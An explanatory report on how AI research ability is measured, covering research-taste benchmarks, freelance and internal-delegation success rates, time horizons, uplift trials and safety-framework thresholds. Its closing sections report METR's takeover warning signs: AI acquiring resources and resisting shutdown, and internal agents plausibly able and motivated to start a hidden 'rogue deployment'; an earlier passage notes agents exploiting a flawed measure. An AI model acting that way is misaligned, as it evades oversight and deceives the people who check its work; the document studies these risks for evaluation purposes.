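Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, matching 60% of the labels, and the lowest scored 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is only just outside the range expected from guessing. If all 19 models guessed independently, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one scored above that range.

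Fable 5's result probably reflects more than luck, though. When it reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. The two versions use the same pairs, so they aren't independent evidence, but longer reasoning shouldn't improve the score of a model that is only guessing.

Part of the shortfall seems to arise because the models often judged proposals by how well they answered the question that had prompted them. The instructions, which both the researchers and the models saw, said not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

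Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). A score below chance may mean that a model consistently prefers something the researchers disliked, and better instructions could partly fix that.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this, since researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models typically wrote at most a few thousand tokens and, according to the commenter, could not search the web. *TASTE* therefore mostly measures first impressions, whereas someone choosing a real four-month project would read the related papers and ask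 colleagues.

The filtering also affects the comparison with people. TASTE contains only pairs on which a researcher had a firm opinion, so the models are failing on cases that should be easier. On ordinary pairs, the experts barely agreed with one another, and an AI system could hardly do much worse. People's advantage on TASTE may therefore matter more for rejecting clearly weak projects than for everyday choices between two plausible ones.

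### METR's judgment tasks

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes eight open-ended challenges that METR gave agents, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. At the time, agents could already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks.

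The same contrast appeared within a single model. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. These were mostly failures of taste, because nothing prevented the model from doing the right analysis.

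For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Press accounts give two findings that appear to conflict. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal gives the same two findings and describes the designs as not good enough for METR to use.

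The two findings are compatible if "the bar" is a minimum standard of quality, since a design can come close to that standard without being worth a research team's time. On this reading, the models improved a good deal in a year but still produced nothing METR wanted. The task is closer to real research than TASTE is, because the models had to produce an idea as well as recognize one. But METR's staff are judging designs for their own needs, and a design they reject might suit someone else.

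The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a test of this kind in September, evaluating Opus 5.5 on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of arguments that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues assembled. Experts rated the arguments because nobody can look up the right answer. A model could fail such a test because it reasons badly or because its philosophical views differ from the raters', and a single score can't show which.

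METR has only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are especially hard to quantify. Judgment has no curve comparable to the one for time horizons, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time.

### Predicting how experiments turn out

Predicting results is the easiest part of research taste to grade, because someone can run the experiment. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to predict which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks.

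A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 such pairs, with a tool for finding related papers, was right on 64.4% of pairs about language processing, compared with 48.9% for 25 experts in the field. On the full set of 1,585 test pairs, it reached 77%. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model without this training, did no better than chance.

This is good evidence that AI systems can learn one part of taste from records of past experiments, and that human experts do poorly at it. It doesn't show that a model can choose what to study, because researchers had already decided that both ideas were worth trying and which benchmarks mattered. Training also requires thousands of comparable results, which exist for methods that many groups test in the same way but not for a new field. Accuracy was lower on unpublished ideas, at 63.6%.

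A related experiment raises doubts about using expert opinion as an answer key. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas written by either people or a language model, and each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying one out. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or the model had written the idea. Scores fell much more between the proposal and the finished project for the model's ideas than for the human ones.

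So the model's ideas turned out worse than they had looked on paper, and the experts who read the proposals had not foreseen this. TASTE measures how well a model agrees with the judgments experts make from reading proposals. A model could match every label and still choose projects that fail, or it could disagree with the researchers because it was right.

### Automated researchers and mathematical proofs

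AI systems have produced their strongest research results on problems with a clear target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents at Anthropic to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

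These agents did research that people in the field are paid to do, and did it better by the chosen measure. But they could try a method, see whether the score improved, and try another, so they had much less need to predict which method would work. People had also already decided that sycophancy was worth reducing and that the score measured it well enough. Comparing the best methods from each side also favors whichever side can try more of them.

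The result is therefore better evidence of effective search than of the ability to choose a problem. Search still covers a lot of research, because once someone has built a good measure of a problem, much of the remaining work is trying to improve the score. Building the measure would then be the scarce skill, and designing evaluations is the task where METR's staff found nothing they could use.

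AI proofs of famous open problems are more impressive, but they don't show whether an AI system can choose worthwhile problems itself. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026, had been on mathematicians' lists of important problems for more than a century, so choosing it required no taste from the AI system.

Finding a proof may still require taste, because a proof checker confirms only that each step follows from the ones before, not that an intermediate result will help. A mathematician may prove ten true lemmas and not find out for months that none of them helps. Finding a long proof therefore requires either good judgment about which lemmas to pursue or an enormous number of attempts. The proof looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, one would need to know how many approaches the system abandoned and how it decided to abandon them.

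Some results do suggest this kind of judgment. Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes OpenAI's claim that its system proved the exponent is 9/4. If the proof is correct, a system that only followed the prevailing guess would have spent its time trying to prove something false.

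In other cases, a person supplied part of the direction. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Such a result is evidence of what people and agents can do together, but it is little evidence of how well the agents would have done without Pagano.

### Whether taste is a separate bottleneck

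If taste is separate from the skills that training already improves, AI research could speed up enormously on well-defined problems while people still have to choose the problems. The way models learn gives a reason to expect this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and cautions that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. Results on TASTE fit this pattern, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the leading models on agentic benchmarks.

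That evidence is weaker than it looks, because TASTE is too small to detect gradual progress, such as a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% over a year. Reliably distinguishing 55% accuracy from guessing would take nearly 800 independent pairs. TASTE has only 92 pairs, which aren't fully independent because they draw on the same 50 proposals.

There is also some evidence that taste improves with general capability. Fable 5 judged proposals better when it reasoned for longer, and the designs that METR rated went from clearly bad to borderline within about a year. Baig and colleagues themselves expect that future models could close the gap on TASTE. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, a specially trained GPT-4.1 easily beat o3, which suggests a third possibility, that taste doesn't come automatically with a stronger model but developers can train it where they have records of results.

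"Taste" probably won't be a single bottleneck. Predicting the results of standard experiments already looks trainable. The evidence for trainability is weakest for choosing problems in a field without agreed measures, which is also the skill that existing tests measure worst.

### Running more experiments instead

AI systems might not need good taste if they can run far more experiments than people. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* introduced RE-Bench to compare agents with human experts under equivalent conditions. Its results include the best score from k attempts. An agent with many mediocre ideas and one excellent one does well on that measure, as long as something can identify the excellent idea.

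Whether this works depends mainly on costs. Let q be the share of experiments that turn out to be worthwhile, d the cost of designing one, r the cost of running it and v the cost of checking the result. The average cost of a worthwhile result is then

(d + r + v) / q

Suppose that 20% of an expert's experiments are worthwhile and each takes $1,000 of the expert's time to design. Only 2% of an agent's experiments are worthwhile, but each costs $10 to design. The numbers are invented, but they show how the answer changes:

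| Situation | Expert's cost per worthwhile result | Agent's cost per worthwhile result |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs $10, checking is free | $5,050 | $1,000 |
| Running costs $10, a person spends $500 of time checking | $7,550 | $26,000 |
| Running costs $10,000, checking is free | $55,000 | $500,500 |

The agent's hit rate is a tenth of the expert's in every row. When experiments are cheap and a program can check them, the agent still produces worthwhile results at a fifth of the expert's cost. When checking is free, the agent and the expert cost the same per worthwhile result if each experiment costs $100 to run. Above that price, the expert's taste makes their results cheaper. If people have to review each result, the agent's worthwhile results cost more than the expert's even when the experiments themselves cost almost nothing.

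More experiments also produce more false alarms. Suppose a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If 20% of the ideas are good, 80% of the positive results are real. If only 2% are good, about 25% are real. An agent can fix much of this by repeating the experiments that came out positive, which in the second case are only 6.5% of the total. After a second positive result, about 84% of the surviving findings would be real. But repetition doesn't help if the measure is wrong, because an agent that has found a way to exploit it will succeed again on the second try.

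Extra attempts also bring diminishing returns. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Raising the average quality by one standard deviation therefore improves the best idea slightly more than going from ten attempts to 100, and clearly more than going from 100 to 1,000.

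The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues worked on small models, where a failed attempt uses little computing power, so making many attempts should be most effective there. A developer can't try every promising method on its largest model, because each test takes far more computing power. Someone has to decide which small-scale successes to test at full size, and small experiments help with that decision only if their results predict results on large models.

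## How agents do on real work

Benchmark designers pick tasks they can describe completely and score easily. In real work, where someone needs the result, an agent's success rate depends on several things that a benchmark holds fixed.

People choose which tasks to delegate to agents. An engineer who has learned that an agent is good with log files and bad with database changes will send it the log files. The agent's success rate can rise because the agent improved or because the engineer got better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

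Much of the context is unwritten. A manager who asks for the sales slides "in the usual format" assumes the reader has seen last quarter's slides and knows which regions the company merged in May. A colleague knows these things or whom to ask, but an agent has only the request and the files it can open.

Real work is also judged by a client or colleague instead of a program. A program can confirm that the totals in a spreadsheet are right, but a client may reject the spreadsheet because the totals are hard to find.

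### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers have already done for pay. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork. They include product animations, architectural drawings, small video games, audio editing and data dashboards. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few were much larger, so the averages are 28.9 hours and $633.

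Each project comes with the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files and works alone. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The index is the percentage of projects that pass.

Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require conversation with the client or whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The index therefore tests whether an agent can handle awkward file formats and meet human standards of quality, but not whether it can find out what a client wants.

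In October 2025, the best agent's work passed on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Agents delivered files that would not open, videos much shorter than the brief asked for, and work that was complete but looked amateurish. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sampling error on 240 projects is about six percentage points either way, so chance can't explain a 20-point lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers this result alone enough to show that the model can do tasks that no AI could do before.

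The scores can be compared very roughly with METR's time horizons. Press reports put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours. With the slope METR usually finds, an agent with that horizon should succeed on about 78% of tasks that take 11.5 hours, the median length of the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra passed on 21% of the projects, which would correspond to a horizon of about three hours if they were all of median length. Likely reasons for the difference are the kind of work, much of it visual, and the use of human judges. Familiarity doesn't explain it, because the freelancers and METR's contractors were both new to their projects.

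Progress on the index has been fast, however. Scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year. On the same curve, that is 4.7 doublings of the horizon, or about one every two and a half months, which is faster than on METR's own tasks. Some of this is probably catching up, since an agent that learns to open and inspect video files can attempt many projects that it used to fail automatically.

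An employer's standard may be harder to meet than a freelance client's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. Other tests that rely on a judge rank the models differently. Mowshowitz notes that the cheaper Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on two of them, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, so a big gain on one kind of real work doesn't guarantee a gain on another.

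### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

AI companies can study far more tasks than a benchmark contains, because their own staff use agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18 with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

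| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody timed people doing these tasks. An earlier OpenAI post, also titled *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), describes how the company first measured success. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had done what the researcher asked, and OpenAI left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a human would need. It updated the method for the November comparison, but the human times are still estimates.

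Leaving out uncertain cases probably makes the agents look more capable than they are. A crashed program or a passing test leaves a clear record, but a subtly wrong research summary may not, so the remaining tasks are likely to be easier to verify than researchers' work in general.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the agents. This effect could be large. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and the agents never improved, raising the share of monitoring from zero to 39% would lift the overall success rate from 25% to 46%, about as large an increase as OpenAI reported. Monitoring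 was also one of the uses that grew most between January and August.

Changes in how people use agents can also lower the success rate. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. People who trust an agent more give it harder work, and some of that work will be harder in ways that the estimated time doesn't reflect. The success rate rose in both time bands. Better delegation is unlikely to explain all of that increase, but the data can't show how much it explains.

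Researchers' opinions of the agents were mixed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that interviewees criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. People evidently value agents highly even when the agents fail more than half of the longer tasks.

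Part of the explanation is that researchers step in to help. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention, so the total success rate on tasks of that length was more than double the unaided rate. An intervention could be a correction that saved the project or a sentence of missing context, and counting both as failures of autonomy makes the agents look less competent than they are.

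### From an index of benchmarks to a time horizon

Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results, includes similar data on its own staff's use of agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares both companies' figures with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks and concludes that the extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks.

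METR hasn't measured every model that the companies use, so Naam's comparison relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds this index from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together. The index can compare two models that share no benchmarks, as long as results from other models link them. For example, if model A beats model B on an old benchmark, and model C beats A on a new one, the index can place C above B.

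Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By its November 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

To convert an index score into a horizon, one can take the models that have both an index score and a METR horizon, fit a line relating their scores to the logarithms of their horizons, and use it to estimate the horizon of any other model. If the index rises 14 points a year while the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to about 4.2 points, so rating a model just five points too high would more than double its estimated horizon.

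Naam makes the comparison at 80% success, with these results:

| Benchmark-based horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the index score of the same model | 33 | 41 |
| From the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast published in 2025 | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the frontier index score on September 1, 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

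Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If the first row uses the same internal figures, its converted horizons are between six and seven hours.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If tasks in the two bands take about three and six hours, a logistic curve through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure, but estimating it means extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands.

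The same curve for March gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam emphasizes this slow growth and argues that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. That appears to be true at 80%, but at 50%, performance on real work at OpenAI has improved only somewhat more slowly than on METR's benchmark tasks, and performance on the Remote Labor Index has improved faster.

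### How much the replies explain

Naam lists three objections from critics: the index might be the wrong measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the tasks in the companies' data might be impossible.

The complaint about the index is partly justified, because the index combines tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and coding, and a model can gain points without getting better at long tasks. But to produce a ratio of 33 by itself, the index would have to overrate the models by about 21 points, or a year and a half of progress. METR's measurements also limit how large the error could be. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours under its standard rule for cheating, which implies an 80% horizon of two to three hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours. Naam's converted figure for OpenAI, about six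 and a half hours, is between these. The conversion could explain a factor of about three if OpenAI's researchers mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the ratio if they mostly used GPT-6 Astra.

Differences between companies matter for the largest ratios. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that still receives new comments, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the index has risen differently for each developer. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, and its models then caught up and took the lead. Comparing OpenAI's internal results with a frontier that another company may have set is unfair, and using the same model on both sides divides Naam's ratios by about four. The ratios of 33 and 41 already include this correction, so Anthropic's lead can't shrink them further.

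Anthropic's agents could still do better on real work than their index scores predict. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude took the lead on 26% of the company's own AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Taking the lead means that Claude did most of a task itself from a broad prompt, with people supervising. Claude supplied some of the ratings, and the figure can't be converted into an unaided success rate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't compare the agents' real work with their index scores themselves.

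Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for Naam's argument. Researchers ask agents to find bugs that turn out to be hardware faults, to analyze data that nobody saved, or to finish experiments that they later cancel. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but a company's records include whatever people asked for. If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, so the 80% horizon stays near zero however good agents become. This might be why OpenAI's 80% horizon barely grew while its 50% horizon more than doubled.

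The size of the effect depends on what share of the tasks were impossible, which nobody has published. If 20% of OpenAI's tasks in both bands were impossible, agents would have succeeded on about 58% of the feasible shorter tasks and 44% of the feasible longer ones. Their 80% horizon on feasible tasks would be about 46 minutes instead of 17, which is less than three times as long. Impossible tasks would have to be much more common than that to explain most of the gap, and agents' 79% success at monitoring training runs suggests that they aren't, at least for that work.

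A difference in how well the humans know the code may explain more than any of these. METR's human times come from newcomers to a project, and on METR's own code its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task that OpenAI labels as two hours could count as ten hours or more on METR's scale. OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time a human would take, so it's unclear how much of this applies.

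Multiplying the factor of five for familiarity by the factor of nearly three for impossible tasks gives about 14, which would reduce Naam's ratio for OpenAI from 33 to between two and three. The rest could come from unclear requests and from work that passes a test but that a colleague wouldn't accept. The weaker results on METR's new judgment tasks, which Newsroom America reported, are consistent with this explanation.

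Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what counts as an hour of work and in which tasks enter the data, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. But Naam's practical point still holds. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code and wants an agent to finish four out of five jobs without help can delegate only tasks that take minutes, and would badly overestimate that limit by relying on a benchmark horizon of several hours.

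### When agents help people

An agent that often fails alone can still save its user time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the person does the task by hand after each failure, the task takes an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. At a 23% success rate, the saving is only 6%. If briefing and checking take an hour and a half, the person loses time even at 46%. Whether AI makes someone faster therefore depends heavily on how long checking takes, which unaided success rates don't measure.

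Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI makes experienced open-source developers faster. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterward they still believed that it had.

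The slowdown is now history, because it concerns tools that are well over a year old and people who knew their own code extremely well. METR's attempt to repeat the trial shows how hard the effect has become to measure. The second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
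|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, which makes it unclear how many hours to count toward each.

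A trial can miss most of a speed-up if developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven tasks and 60% on three others, all of equal length. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer submits only the first seven, the trial finds a saving of 5%. METR believes that AI probably did speed up these developers by early 2026, but it can't tell from its data by how much.

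Self-reported gains are larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is this large. The first trial is also a good reason for doubt, because developers in it felt faster when they were slower.

Productivity gains are hard to measure partly because AI changes which tasks people do. METR separates the speed-up on tasks people did before, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. A researcher might start making interactive charts because an agent can build one in five minutes, when making it by hand would take several hours more. But that researcher would never have spent those hours on charts, so the gain in value is much smaller than the value of several hours' work. The amount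 of code produced can also overstate the gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* that this plausibly implies a more than twofold uplift for individual researchers, far less than eightfold.

A fixed task avoids some of these difficulties, because participants can't choose work that suits the AI or withhold work that does. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) as much as possible in eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight,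 so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

The figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already helped on this task, the total speed-up from Fable 5 is larger than 1.8. The design also counts only human time, which is right for measuring whether a researcher gets more done but leaves out the cost of running the models.

Agents are strongest on work with easily measured results, such as the running time of a script. The gain could be much smaller on a task whose result a colleague has to read and judge. METR could test this with the same design, but it would need experts to score every result.

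## Milestones and thresholds for autonomous AI research

Success rates and speed-ups change gradually, but many decisions about AI are yes-or-no and require a threshold. A company must decide whether to tighten its security before training the next model. An outside evaluator has to judge whether a model has passed the point at which the company planned to act. A forecaster who puts a date on automated research needs an event that people will later agree has happened.

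Each threshold defines "autonomous" in terms people can check. Some specify a task and how much help people may give, while others depend on whether the system could take over the jobs of a company's research staff. A threshold can also be based on how much faster research goes, which limits human help only indirectly. A tenfold speedup leaves researchers at most six minutes for work that used to take an hour, while a twofold speedup still lets them do up to half of that work themselves.

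### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

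This definition covers the task and the human help but gives no success rate. OpenAI based its declaration on its own measurements and did not name a deciding score. In its data, agents had needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. That doesn't contradict the claim, since human interns need correcting too, but someone who expects an intern to finish a day's work without help could reject the claim on the same evidence.

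OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI has now set a date of March 2028 for its second goal, an "automated AI researcher". OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, while Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. The two descriptions are compatible if people only approve or stop the work, but neither includes a test for whether OpenAI has succeeded.

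The main difference between the intern and the researcher is who chooses the direction. OpenAI sorts its agents' work with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. The agents' work grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of what they wrote.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

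A safety framework is a company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities, and its thresholds mark when stronger protections should apply. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways to meet the threshold for AI research. The first is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost.

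Anthropic calls the second way "dramatic acceleration". It has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate;
- the rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations;
- automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power;
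- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

If computing power kept growing at its usual pace, doubling the rate of AI progress would require algorithms to improve three times as fast as normal. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress, a factor of 81, in one year. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

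The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with a 2024 baseline, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI sustain for several months a pace at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

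Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also separates acceleration from replacement. Its acceleration level requires AI to speed up AI progress substantially, for example by doubling its rate. Its automation level requires a system that can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost.

### The forecasters' milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, needed milestones whose arrival it could forecast. Its first milestone in 2025 was the "superhuman coder". A company with such a system could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The group's later forecasts use an "automated coder", which could do all of an AI project's coding in place of its programmers.

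Neither milestone requires research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. The group requires it only for the "superhuman AI researcher", which could do all AI research without human researchers. Because the milestones are separate, a forecaster can predict that AI will automate coding soon but acquire research taste much later.

### METR's two lines and the self-sustaining system

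METR treats two thresholds as warning signs of an AI takeover. In its late 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it defined one as AI making AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it. The other is an AI system that can acquire and keep the resources it needs to run, and resist shutdown, without human help. This second concern is older, and evaluators tested GPT-4 for it before the model's release in 2023. Such tests usually give a model separate parts of the job in a controlled setting.

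METR judged in late 2025 that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to reach either threshold in the following six months. On the first, it reasoned that people often need more than 10% of the original writing time to review, correct and understand AI-written code, so a tenfold speed-up would require close to full automation of engineering, with hardly any checking. On the second, it argued that a system trying to avoid detection would need to be far more reliable than benchmarks require.

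Both arguments relied on METR's estimate that an OpenAI model would have a 50% time horizon of at most 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too short for either danger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours in February, but by November press reports put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. That is too long to rule out that a system has crossed either threshold, though it doesn't show that any has.

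The newest evidence on independent operation comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, which describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found it plausible that the companies' internal agents could have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge, and that they had a motive to do so. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going once people try to remove it. An agent inside a company can also use the company's computers, whereas a self-sustaining system would have to obtain its own.

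### The lines compared

| Line | Task | Human help allowed | Standard of success | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research intern | Well-defined research tasks, some lasting days | People choose and direct the work | Completes the tasks, by OpenAI's measurements | Not stated |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | Whole research projects | Supervision | No published test | Not stated |
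| OpenAI, High (2025) | Assisting every researcher | People lead | As useful as a strong mid-career engineer | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | AI research as a whole | None for full automation; any for the speed test | Superhuman research scientist, or a new generation in a fifth of the time | Several months for the speed test |
| Anthropic, substitution | All work of its research scientists and engineers | None from those staff | Full replacement at up to five times the cost | Implied by replacement |
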